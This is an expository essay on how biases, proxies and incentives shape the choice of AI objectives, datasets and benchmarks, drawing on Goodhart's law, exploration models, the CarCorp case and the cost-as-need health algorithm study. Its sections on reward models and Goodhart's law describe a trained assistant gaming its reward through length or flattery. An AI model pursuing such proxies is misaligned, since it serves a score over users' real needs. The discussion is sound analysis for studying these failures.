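# Cognitive and organisational biases in the choice of objectives for AI development

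## How objectives, datasets and evaluations are chosen

AI developers decide what to train a system for, which data to train it on and which tests to judge it by. They make these decisions with incomplete information, against deadlines, among colleagues with strong opinions. Psychologists, economists and organisational researchers have described several tendencies that can distort these choices. People search where information is easy to get instead of where the answer most likely is (the streetlight effect). They give an attribute more weight because it is expressed as a number (quantification fixation). They argue for one reading of the evidence to win, instead of testing several readings against each other (advocacy). Groups that want agreement suppress their doubts (groupthink).

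A narrow objective is sometimes the right one, though, and it is easy to see these tendencies where they are absent. Distinguishing biased choices from sound ones requires some vocabulary and a clear picture of what developers decide.

### Two meanings of "bias"

Most writing on "AI bias" concerns a model's outputs, such as a hiring system that scores one group of applicants lower than another. Malone-Gawu (2025) uses the word in that sense in *Beyond the Algorithm*. She interviewed nine practitioners about social bias in AI systems, and they traced it partly to organisations that put speed ahead of reflection, though nine interviews are too few to show how common that is.

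The other meaning of bias is systematic error in people's thinking. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes this human bias from statistical bias, which comes from unrepresentative samples and distorting algorithms, and systemic bias, which comes from institutional procedures that favour some social groups. Teams bring human bias to their assumptions about which data to use, which models to develop and whether a task needs AI at all. Even if a team reasons impeccably, its model may treat groups unequally because the available records reflect unequal treatment. Conversely, a team may pick a foolish objective and build a model that meets it with perfect statistical accuracy.

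A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard of good reasoning. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a broad account in which bias is a systematic departure from a norm. His reviewer objects in *Bias* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews) that this account includes too much. Somebody who always makes the same slip in long division is mistaken, but we wouldn't normally call them biased. Nor would we call people biased for concluding long ago, from the evidence they had, that the sun goes round the earth. Similarly, an AI team that trusted a test later found to be worthless may still have judged well on what it knew at the time. Anyone who alleges bias therefore has to say which standard the team broke, and on what evidence.

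### From a broad aim to a launch

Suppose a company gives one of its teams a single instruction: make the assistant helpful. (The company and the assistant are invented.)

The team first has to decide what "helpful" means, since the word could describe both an obliging answer and one that tells the user their plan is bad. Helpfulness is a construct, a quality people care about but cannot observe directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) give socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness as examples, and they point out that some constructs, including fairness, have several conflicting meanings. Disputes over which meaning to adopt are disputes about values, and Jacobs and Wallach would rather people argued them as such than hid them in the mathematics. If the team settles on "the user gets done what they came to do", that definition is reasonable, but it leaves out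 whether the user learned anything and whether the answer harmed somebody else.

The team can't see whether users got things done, so it uses clicks on the thumbs-up button as a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for a construct. A proxy can go wrong in ways that the people using it don't notice. Jacobs and Wallach describe models in American healthcare that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's needs. People with equal needs but poorer access to care had cost less, so the models underestimated their needs; of the patients whom one such model selected for extra help, only 18% were Black. With the thumbs-up button, the team learns nothing from users who never click, and it credits answers that please users at first but fail later. Proxies also stand in for other proxies, forming what Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, call a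 "chain of proxies".

During training, the assistant produces far more practice answers than people could rate, so the team trains a second model, a reward model, to predict from an answer's text whether a user would approve. The predicted score is used as the reward signal, which means that training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Raising that score is now the assistant's objective. An objective is whatever a system or a team is set to improve, so the team has one too if its manager watches the thumbs-up rate. But a reward model can learn to score anything that tends to accompany approval. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, the reward model may learn to score length, and training then yields longer answers that are no better. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), which deals with measures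 computed from text, states more generally that variation in a proxy should come from the construct and not from topic, style or length.

The team takes the ratings from the company's existing logs of past conversations, which include users' clicks, because interviewing users a week later would be expensive and take months. The logs overrepresent the people who use the assistant most, a problem that Schwartz and colleagues call activity bias. They contain nothing from people who gave up on the assistant, and little about tasks it did so badly that users stopped asking it to do them.

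For its evaluation, the team then writes a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and fills it with questions that have known answers so that a script can mark them. It also compares the thumbs-up rates of the old and new versions. Construct validity is the degree to which each test measures the construct it is meant to measure, here helpfulness. Nobody can compare a test with helpfulness itself, so the team has to check validity indirectly. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) sets out the classic approach of the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, which uses theory to predict what the construct should correlate with, what it should be distinct from and how stable it should be, then checks whether the measure behaves accordingly. Evidence that thumbs-up rates track task completion and not merely flattery would support their validity. If they fail the check, the fault may lie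 in the measure or in the team's idea of helpfulness. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is always a matter of degree, and they warn against checking a measure only against others with the same flaw. Scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending that are based on arrest records will probably agree with other scores based on arrest records, just as a thumbs-up rate will probably agree with a reward model trained on thumbs-ups.

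The causal version of this question may be more useful to a developer. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) examines whether a causal question stays the same when a proxy replaces the real outcome. A team might want to know how a change in training affects helpfulness, but measure its effect on clicks. Clicks and helpfulness might correlate across ordinary conversations yet respond differently to that change.

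Finally, a committee decides whether to launch. It has a table showing that both numbers rose and a memo from a tester who finds the new version a bit ingratiating. There were reservations at every earlier step (about the silent users, the long answers and the tasks without a known answer), but few of them are in the table. The committee launches, and the team that moved the numbers gets a larger budget. That team will build its next dataset from the new version's logs. Schwartz and colleagues describe development as this kind of loop, in which early decisions, and who had the power to make them, affect later stages. Real projects also run in the opposite order, with a team using the logs it already has to decide what "helpful" will mean.

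### Goodhart's law

Once the team trains on thumbs-ups, the relation between thumbs-ups and helpfulness may change. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in the context of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

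*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. All four could affect our assistant.

- Regressional: clicks and helpfulness correlate imperfectly, so the answers with the highest scores owe part of their score to something other than help.
- Extremal: the relation holds over the usual range and fails outside it. A somewhat fuller answer is better, and a twenty-page one is useless. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that weak optimisation may give no warning of the break.
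- Causal: long answers and good answers have a common cause, so lengthening an answer does nothing for its quality.
- Adversarial: somebody games the measure, for instance by paying people to click.

Pursuing a proxy does not always harm the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the analysis. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ (xi) is the discrepancy, meaning everything else that affects the measure. For the assistant, G is helpfulness and ξ includes flattery, length and a confident tone. They represent optimisation by keeping only the cases in which M exceeds a threshold m, and raising m.

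If G and ξ both follow bell curves, and G varies more than ξ does, the goal keeps rising. The expected value of G among the surviving cases approaches

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m,

where a is the variance of G, b the variance of ξ and c their covariance. With a = 3, b = 1 and c = 0, every extra point of score brings about three quarters of a point of helpfulness. Yet among the survivors the correlation between M and G shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case, and it is benign as far as the users are concerned. It's less so for a team that has to choose between two excellent candidate versions, because by then the difference in their scores says next to nothing about which one helps more.

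If ξ is heavy-tailed, however, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, a very high score most likely reflects a very large discrepancy. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large discrepancies also go together with low values of the goal, and the expected value of G falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. An assistant would resemble this example if flattery occasionally earned enormous scores and the flattering answers were also the least helpful. As Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge, a developer observes neither G nor ξ, and so cannot check directly which case applies.

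### Five explanations for a narrow objective

Suppose the team has spent a year raising the assistant's thumbs-up rate and has never checked whether its advice worked. Bias might explain this, but at least four other explanations are also possible.

The outsider attributes the choice to an error of judgement. On this view, a follow-up study was the better use of the year by the team's own standard and on evidence it already had, but the team passed it over because the click data were already available. *Streetlight Effects* (Khurana, 2023) describes researchers' tendency to study what is easy to study as a psychological bias of this kind. If this explains the choice, the choice should change when the same facts are presented differently, for example when the neglected outcome has its own number or appears at the top of the memo. The error should also occur where nobody gains from it.

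People on the team may also know that clicks are a poor guide but choose them because their promotions depend on clicks. This private incentive resembles what Schwartz and colleagues call funding bias, where somebody reports skewed results to satisfy a financial backer. If asked in confidence, such people would accurately describe how useful the measure is, which a team that had misjudged it could not do. That test is not very reliable, because people often come to believe what serves their interests. A better test is to change what the company rewards, keep the evidence the same, and see whether the choice of objective changes.

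Free-riding can occur without a mistake or a bonus scheme. Suppose ten companies would all benefit from knowing whether advice works, and any of them could pay for the study, but the findings would soon be common knowledge. Each has reason to wait for another to pay. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) model a similar situation, in which explorers bear their own costs and everybody sees the results. When one option is already known to be fairly good, rational agents may all settle for it, even though the group would do better if some of them tried the unknown ones. They attribute the loss to a gap between individual and social incentives, and explicitly not to bounded rationality, so their explanation rivals Khurana's for what looks like the same behaviour. One way to distinguish the two explanations is to consider what a company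 would do if it bore all the costs and collected all the benefits. A free-rider would now run the study, whereas a company that had been ignoring it by mistake would continue to do so. Competition could also help distinguish free-riding from the pressure to show a funder good numbers. In the model, free-riding weakens as latecomers' rewards shrink, but the pressure from funders would probably persist or grow under competition.

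A selection effect can produce a narrow set of projects even if nobody chose narrowly. The company may have begun with twelve varied projects on helpfulness and cut those that had no quantitative result after six months. An outsider who sees only the remaining projects will conclude that the staff care only about clicks. The evidence is in the discarded proposals and cancelled projects. If selection is at work, the starting pool was broad, and the mix changed without the individuals in it changing their views. If there is such a filter, the reason the company uses it may be one of the other four.

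The remaining possibility is that the team prioritised correctly. The follow-up study may have been too expensive for the little it would settle, while clicks were easy to collect and good enough for the improvements then within reach. Hoelzemann and colleagues find that information about a high-value option improves results even though everyone then crowds onto it, so crowding alone does not show that a choice was mistaken. It would support this account if gains on the proxy carried over to outcomes that the team did not train on, which is close to a check that *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) recommends for proxies in general. It would also help if the team moved on to the harder question once the easy gains ran out. Good results alone don't show that the team chose well, since a careless choice can turn out well. The choice is much easier to judge if the team wrote down at the start of the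 year what it expected from each route and what would make it switch.

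## Searching where data already exist

The streetlight effect takes its name from a joke. A police officer finds a man groping on the ground at midnight. The man explains that he lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue but is looking for it here because the light is better. *Joke* (O'Toole, 2013) traced this version to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924, the earliest printing then known. In later versions, the man is drunk and searches for his keys under a streetlight.

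The man who searches under the lamppost is foolish only because he knows he dropped his money elsewhere. The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023) argues that somebody who has no idea where their wallet fell should start under the lamp, where searching is easy, as long as they are prepared to try the dark alley later. AI developers are usually in this position, since they rarely know in advance which objective or dataset will prove useful. A critic would therefore have to show that a team kept working where the data were for too long, not just that it started there.

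### A model in which nobody reasons badly

Hoelzemann and colleagues explain how a whole group can keep searching where data already exist without anyone in it making a mistake. In the June 2025 revision of their model, several agents, which could be companies or research groups, choose among projects over two periods. There are at least as many agents as projects. Each project has a low, medium or high value (L, M or H). The agents know how common each value is but not which projects have it.

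In the first period, the agents choose projects one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not their results. At the end of the period, everyone learns the value of every project tried. The agents then choose again and can switch to a project that did well for someone else. Two agents who pick the same project both receive its full value. Each agent aims to maximise the expected total value they receive over the two periods.

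An agent that explores gives up what it could have earned on a known project, and it bears that loss alone while everyone sees the result. If the agents start with no data, all the projects look equally good, so an agent loses nothing by picking one that nobody else has picked, and the group gains information for the second period. The agents therefore spread out across all the projects, then all move to the best one in the second period.

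Now suppose that one project's value is public from the start. If it is high, everybody takes that project twice. If it is low, they avoid it and explore the rest. The trouble comes with a medium project. Let p, q and r be the probabilities that a project is low, medium or high. An unknown project is then worth, on average,

E = pL + qM + rH.

An agent who tries one in the first period gives up M − E. In return it may discover a high-value project to use in the second period, which is worth r(H − M) on average. Every agent settles on the medium project, in both periods, if the loss is bigger than the gain:

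M − E > r(H − M).

Whether the group is then worse off depends on what it would have earned without the data. Each agent would have earned E on average in the first period and the value of the best project in the second. With n projects, the expected value of the best one is

B = pⁿL + [(1 − r)ⁿ − pⁿ]M + [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ]H.

The three terms cover the cases in which every project is low, the best is medium, and at least one is high. An agent who settles on the medium project earns 2M, so the data reduce the group's payoff if

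2M < E + B.

The harm occurs only if M is high enough to attract each agent but low enough that the group would have done better by searching.

### An illustration with five projects

In this example with invented numbers, five agents face five projects. Each project has a 0.6 probability of being low (worth 0), 0.3 of being medium (worth 4) and 0.1 of being high (worth 10).

A project picked without data is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.2 on average. The chance that at least one of the five is high is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. The chance that all five are low is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, so the chance that the best is medium is about 0.51. The best project is therefore worth about 0.513 × 4 + 0.410 × 10 = 6.15 on average, and each agent expects 2.2 + 6.15 = 8.35 in total.

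If everyone knows from the start that one particular project is worth 4, an explorer gives up 4 − 2.2 = 1.8 and can expect 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 0.6 in return, so nobody explores. Each agent takes 4 twice and ends with 8, and the chance of finding a high-value project falls from 0.41 to zero. With the other numbers unchanged, the same happens for any medium value between 2.5 and about 4.29.

The payoff falls by only about 4%, so the agents might not notice anything wrong. The larger loss is that they never learn whether a better project existed.

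The explorer's expected gain of 0.6 leaves out what the other four agents would gain from the same discovery. Counting all five, one agent's exploration gains the group 3.0 and loses it 1.8. Someone directing the group would put one agent on the known project and the other four on the unknown ones, which would raise the average payoff to about 8.62, above the 8.35 that the agents expect with no data. Knowing about the medium project would therefore help a group that could coordinate. A research director can allocate teams this way, so the model fits separate organisations better than teams under one director, unless the director rewards each team only for its own results.

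The harm also depends on how rare high-value projects are. If the chance of one is 0.05 instead of 0.1, and low-value projects are correspondingly more common, agents without data would expect about 6.59, so settling for a sure 8 is best for everyone. If the chance is 0.2, an agent who explores loses 0.8 and gains 1.2, so agents explore for their own benefit. Data on a medium project do harm only when the chance is between these extremes.

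All of these agents know the odds, have accurate data and calculate correctly, so teaching them to reason better would not change how much they explore. They would explore more only if they received more of the benefit or bore less of the cost.

### The mountain game

Real people might not behave like this, because they may care about the group, enjoy a gamble or miscalculate. In December 2024, Hoelzemann and colleagues ran the game online with 180 participants recruited from a pool of students in Vienna. Players in groups of five chose among five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, a 20% chance of a ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond, worth for example 1, 6 and 11. Everyone played 20 rounds of two periods each. In some rounds the players saw from the start which gem one of the mountains held, and in others they saw nothing.

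The basic version, in which players could share a mountain without penalty, had 120 participants and 480 group rounds. These are the raw averages. The last column includes only rounds with a diamond to find.

| Gem shown at the start | Group payoff, as a share of the maximum | Unknown mountains explored | Groups that found a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 83% | 100% |
| Topaz (low) | 75% | 89% | 100% |
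| Ruby (medium) | 68% | 45% | 46% |
| Diamond (high) | 99% | 3% | 100% |

After adjusting for differences between sessions, payoff values and the order of rounds, Hoelzemann and colleagues estimate that showing a ruby lowered the group's payoff by about 5%. They also estimate that it lowered the chance of discovering the best outcome by 56 percentage points (reported as 56%), from certainty to a little under half. The timing also fits the model, since groups that saw a ruby earned more than the no-data groups in the first period but fell behind them by a larger amount in the second.

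Players still explored nearly half of the unknown mountains after seeing a ruby, although the model predicts that they would explore none. One reason may be that choosing the ruby sometimes had only a small advantage. When the gems were worth 2, 6 and 11.5, exploring cost 1.3 on average and brought back 1.1. Attitudes to risk also mattered, with the least risk-averse quarter of players about 17 percentage points more likely than the others to pass up the ruby in the first period. Players who had made more mistakes in the comprehension quiz showed no detectable difference in behaviour, so confusion is probably not the main explanation.

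The link with risk leaves some doubt about the cause. A player might take the ruby because somebody else can do the exploring, or because they dislike gambling. Having one person make all five picks and keep all the proceeds could have separated these motives, but the experiment had no such condition.

The estimated loss of earnings has also changed between versions of the work. In September 2022, Hoelzemann and colleagues reported that individual payoffs fell by 12% in an earlier experiment, run through a laboratory in Toronto. In the May 2024 version, they reported 17%. The estimated fall in discoveries has been steadier, at 48%, 54% and now 56%.

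### Genes that were good enough

Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. People with Tangier disease have extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol. In 1982 a study found a moderate link with a gene called APOA1, and researchers followed it up for years. They did not identify the real cause, mutations in another gene called ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited condition of the colon, found only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991, although the two diseases had similar numbers of publications.

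Two cases are weak evidence, so the study then used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. It classed scores below the 60th percentile as low, those up to the 90th as medium and those above the 90th as high. A gene with a high score counted as a breakthrough. For each disease, the study took the highest-scoring gene that researchers had found by 2000 and followed what happened until 2019.

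In the headline result, which covers 3,864 diseases, a breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely and came 2.8 years later on average when the best early gene was of medium value than when all the early genes were of low value. The main tables cover 4,760 diseases and show smaller effects of 10.5 percentage points and 1.7 years. The larger figures match those from a separate check limited to diseases with more than 25 publications. Some other reasonable choices make the effect on breakthroughs too small to distinguish from chance, such as setting the bar for a breakthrough at the 95th percentile or counting only finds before 1995 as early. The fall in the number of new genes per paper remains under both of those changes, and it began right after researchers found a medium-value gene, with no sign of an earlier decline. The evidence that search narrowed is therefore stronger than the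 evidence that the narrowing reduced or delayed breakthroughs.

A disease with only medium early finds may simply have no strong gene to discover. When the analysis included only diseases for which researchers eventually found a strong gene, the estimated delay shrank to about nine months and was no longer statistically significant.

To get closer to a causal answer, the study used an instrumental variable, which is a factor that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause and so works a little like random assignment. Many human genes have a close counterpart in laboratory mice, and researchers tend to study these genes first because they are cheaper to study. For each disease, the instrument was the share of medium-value genes among the candidate genes with a mouse counterpart. This was 7 out of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome. Where the share is high,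 scientists who start with these genes are more likely to find a medium-value one early, regardless of the disease's other characteristics. The study then compared outcomes using only the differences in early finds that this share predicts.

The estimates are in the same direction and very large. Breakthroughs become 60 percentage points less likely and come about 16 years later. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the comparison group now includes diseases for which researchers had already found a strong gene by 2000, so their breakthrough came before the follow-up began.

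The design also assumes that the share of medium genes affects breakthroughs only through what researchers found early. This may not hold, because a disease with many medium genes among its candidates may have fewer strong ones left to find. Another problem is that the DisGeNET score rises with the number of publications on a gene and disease, and with evidence from mice, so it partly measures the attention a gene has received. Rerunning the main comparison (without the instrument) using scores from 2015 gave a weaker effect, about 5 percentage points and 0.9 years.

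### What competition changes

So far, all agents who choose the same project have received its full value. That is a fair approximation for some of science. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-on projects get about 79% as many citations as similar projects that came first. In business, latecomers can lose much more of the value.

The model represents this by limiting how many agents a project can pay. If the medium project in the illustration pays only the first three agents who choose it, the other two have to look elsewhere, and the group's chance of finding a high-value project rises from zero to 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. A tighter limit leads more agents to explore.

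The experiment's results pointed in this direction. With a limit of three players per mountain, showing a ruby no longer reduced payoffs, but it still cut exploration by about 20 percentage points and discoveries by about 24. The estimate for discoveries rests on only 90 rounds and is statistically weak. With a limit of one player per mountain, the effect disappeared. This was almost inevitable, because five players who each need their own mountain will cover all five whatever they know.

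Among the diseases with the fewest lead scientists, a medium early find made a breakthrough about 17 percentage points less likely. Among those with the most, the estimated reduction was about 4 points and not statistically significant. The paper presents this as evidence that competition offsets the effect. But the second estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be just as large in both groups, and the estimated delays are nearly the same, at 2.5 and 2.3 years. The genetics data are consistent with the idea that competition helps, but they are weak evidence for it.

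### Whether AI laboratories resemble the model

In AI development, the medium project might be an objective that already works tolerably well, such as training an assistant on users' approval. The unknown projects would be objectives that nobody has tried at scale. Some behaviour appears to fit the model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), for instance, cites evidence that research is concentrating on a small set of benchmark datasets. Such crowding can have other causes, though, and nobody appears to have tested the model on AI laboratories. The closest study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), reports that automated research agents relied on simple heuristics to choose benchmarks. Those agents weren't weighing the drawbacks of exploring against what others might discover, so the finding neither supports nor undermines the model.

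AI laboratories publish some results and keep others to themselves. In the illustration, secrecy does not solve the free-riding problem, even though it stops others from benefiting from a discovery. An explorer still gives up 1.8 for an expected 0.6, because that calculation never included the benefit to others. Secrecy encourages exploration only if the discoverer earns more from a secret discovery than from a shared one, for instance by having the market to itself for a while.

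Secrecy also changes the comparison with having no data. If every agent hid both its choices and its results, each would have only its own two attempts to learn from and could expect only about 5.72. A publicly known medium project that guarantees 8 would then be a great improvement. The warning about data drawn from the model therefore applies to fields that share their findings freely, and it may be wrong for a secretive one. This complicates the advice of Hoelzemann and colleagues. They favour broad public mapping of a field, as the Human Genome Project provided, and see merit in delaying the release of intermediate results unless there is strong evidence that a project is a high-value lead. Delaying release helps only if the organisations go on to explore and then share what they find.

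AI laboratories also compete hard, which should weaken the effect. How much it does depends on whether a company can profit by copying a known approach. If five companies can all sell a similar assistant at a profit, their situation is close to the basic model, however hard they compete. But if only the first one or two make money, the rest have good reason to try something else.

The result also depends on the model having only two periods. An explorer in the illustration gives up 1.8 once, but a high-value discovery would bring benefits in every later period, with an expected gain of 0.6 each time. If more than three periods remained after the first, exploring would be worthwhile even for an agent that cared only about itself, although it would still prefer a competitor to go first. A laboratory that plans years ahead should therefore explore more than the model predicts, while one that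 has to show results by the next launch may behave much as the model describes. Hoelzemann and colleagues name a version with continuous learning as a next step.

Researchers could test the idea by adapting the genetics study. They would find cases where a laboratory published a training method that worked moderately well, then compare how many new approaches other laboratories tried in the years before and after. Published papers would show only some of these attempts, because companies' abandoned experiments rarely become public. A fair test would need internal project records from several competing companies.

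## Building targets and datasets from what is available

Passi and Barocas studied a project that a company abandoned, and outsiders seldom learn much about such projects. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company from June to November 2017, conducting more than 50 interviews and writing over 400 pages of field notes. Their main case follows the staff as they reworked a business aim, step by step, into a question that the company's data might be able to answer.

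### From loyal customers to credit scores

A subsidiary that Passi and Barocas call CarCorp sold car dealers "leads", the contact and financial details of people who wanted a car loan but had a poor credit score or a short credit history. CarCorp wanted to keep dealers as customers, and its project manager believed better leads would do that.

The staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all accepted that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they eventually defined one as a person whom that particular dealer would probably finance. Each dealer had its own approval process, so the data scientists now had to match people with the dealers most likely to approve them.

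A model can only learn this from records of dealers' past decisions. CarCorp processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, because they had little incentive to. The data scientists asked the business team to invest in collecting these decisions. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

They chose credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. US law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, but some of its suppliers provided approximate ranges for about a tenth of the leads. The analysts planned to predict the ranges for the rest. But the suppliers divided the scale differently, so one supplier's 476–525 overlapped with another's 451–500. The analysts pointed to market research and some trade wisdom suggesting that a score above 500 greatly improved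 the chance of approval, and simplified the model's task to sorting people into those above 500 and those below.

Too many people were in the 476–525 range, which straddles the cutoff, and the best models did little better than a coin toss. Adding free tax statistics for each zip code didn't help. Data from the credit bureau Experian might have helped, but the data scientist could not tell without buying them, and he found the description on Experian's website unconvincing. The company decided against the purchase and halted the project two months later.

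Every step had a sensible reason, yet the team ended up with a different question from the one it started with. Even a perfect model would have discarded people below 500 whom some dealer would have accepted. But Passi and Barocas point out that in the matching task, a model that learns from dealers' past decisions also learns their prejudices, while a fixed threshold might encourage dealers to consider people they used to turn away. The team did not explicitly debate either consequence.

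The team had identified the better data and asked for them before it fell back on credit scores. Up to that point, the case supports correct prioritisation more than an error of judgement, although the project looks like a search under the lamppost. Free-riding explains the case less well, since a dealer that shared its decisions would probably have received better leads itself. Passi and Barocas report neither the price of more data nor what a working model would have been worth, so an outsider can't tell whether the company gave up too early when it refused to buy more.

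### Making do with existing data

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, looked for the same process in other workplaces. They interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, for about an hour each in late 2023. Participants first described how, in a past project, they had chosen a target variable, the outcome a model learns to predict. They then worked on an invented case, such as predicting which students were "academically at-risk". The interviewer gave them a set of possible outcomes to choose from, and later showed them how accurately a model could predict each one.

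The participants wanted a target that was valid, that a model could predict well, that was simple to explain, that would carry over to other schools or clinics, and that they could afford. They did not treat these five criteria equally. One participant's cut-off for proceeding with a project was a score of 0.7 on a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, where guessing earns 0.5. Validity had no such cut-off, and participants often accepted less of it to make a project simpler or cheaper. Guerdan and colleagues suspect this is because predictive performance comes as a single number, whereas validity requires several kinds of evidence. In several projects, they found what they call standard erosion, in which a team lowers its requirements a little each time it reworks the target.

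When a target failed on one of the criteria, participants had five ways of reworking it:

- Piggybacking means borrowing a target or a measure from earlier work. One participant, who was building an essay-marking tool, adopted the accuracy measure that was standard in the field. The resulting model almost never gave the top mark, although some students would resubmit an essay dozens of times to get it.
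- Composing means combining several outcomes. One participant defined students' "academic work ethic" as the gap between their actual grades and the grades that their test scores predicted.
- Swapping means changing to a different outcome. One participant wanted to predict complications of diabetes, found heart problems too hard to predict, and switched to kidney problems.
- Bridging means predicting something cheap and checking it against something better. One participant used pupils' performance in an early online lesson as a proxy for reading ability, and compared it with proper test scores from the few schools that supplied them.
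- Refining means adjusting a definition in small steps. One participant revised the definition of an animal disease with a vet 20 to 30 times, and accepted that it would still mislabel about 10% of cases.

Swapping is the method most likely to produce a streetlight effect, because a team may end up with whichever question it can best answer with its data. Kidney problems were easier to predict partly because the model's inputs included biomarkers closely related to their definition. The participant knew this and accepted it because the project was meant to demonstrate a prediction method, but would have been stricter with a model for use in a clinic.

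Bridging also starts from convenient data, but it includes a check on whether the convenient measure tracks the better one. There is good evidence that the participant who used it prioritised correctly. Every test takes time away from pupils' lessons, which was a further reason not to collect more scores. The stakes were also fairly low, because the model only helped to evaluate changes to the teaching material.

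The work-ethic measure falls in between. Students who scored badly on it were more willing to copy homework, and its predictions matched who stayed at university and graduated, so it seems to measure something real. But the gap between grades and test scores also reflects illness, a part-time job or a harsh teacher, and these could affect graduation too.

Sometimes the pressure came from colleagues. One participant, a data scientist, measured students' "engagement" with a model that combined several outcomes, and considered it more valid than any single outcome. Product managers and engineers distrusted the model when it contradicted their beliefs about their new features, so the participant used a single outcome that these colleagues regarded as "hard data". The participant could accurately describe what was wrong with the simpler measure, which suggests that the choice came from workplace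 incentives rather than a mistake about the measure's value.

Only one participant reported giving up on a project because of a flaw that no reworking could fix. The model was supposed to find patients with coeliac disease among everyone who came to a general clinic. It predicted test results accurately, but doctors had tested only people who already looked ill. No accuracy score calculated from those records could have revealed the problem, and the participant noticed it only by asking how the patients in the data differed from the patients in the clinic.

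Guerdan and colleagues defend working directly with existing data. They argue that it leads people to solutions they would not have planned, and that stricter planning would often be impractical without a much larger budget. Their interviews support the claim that data scientists think about validity more than critics suppose. But the interviews can't show how often this approach succeeds, because the researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, the participants described their own projects, and nobody tested whether a rejected target would have worked better.

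### Cost as a stand-in for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports such a test of the health-care algorithm described earlier, which used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their needs. American hospitals use the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with their medical records and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for enrolment and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

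The algorithm predicted its target, cost, about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for instance, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, because Black patients received less of it.

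To measure the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase overstates what a better algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance. The researchers therefore trained three new models that differed only in their target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

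| Target the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group also had about 40% more of the conditions that the programme was meant to manage, but accounted for about a quarter less of the costs.

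Doctors did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. That difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the highest predicted number of conditions at each score level would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

The choice of cost had some justification. Insurance claims record costs well, the programme aimed partly to save money, and hospitals, companies and government agencies all used similar models. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted costs. However, Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that such programmes don't reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent medical crises and increase spending on some other kinds of care.

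The manufacturer also had an alternative that CarCorp lacked. It could have predicted health without collecting new data, because diagnoses were already among the algorithm's inputs. After the researchers contacted it, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the rest of the model unchanged. When the study appeared, the manufacturer and the researchers were still working on a version for general use.

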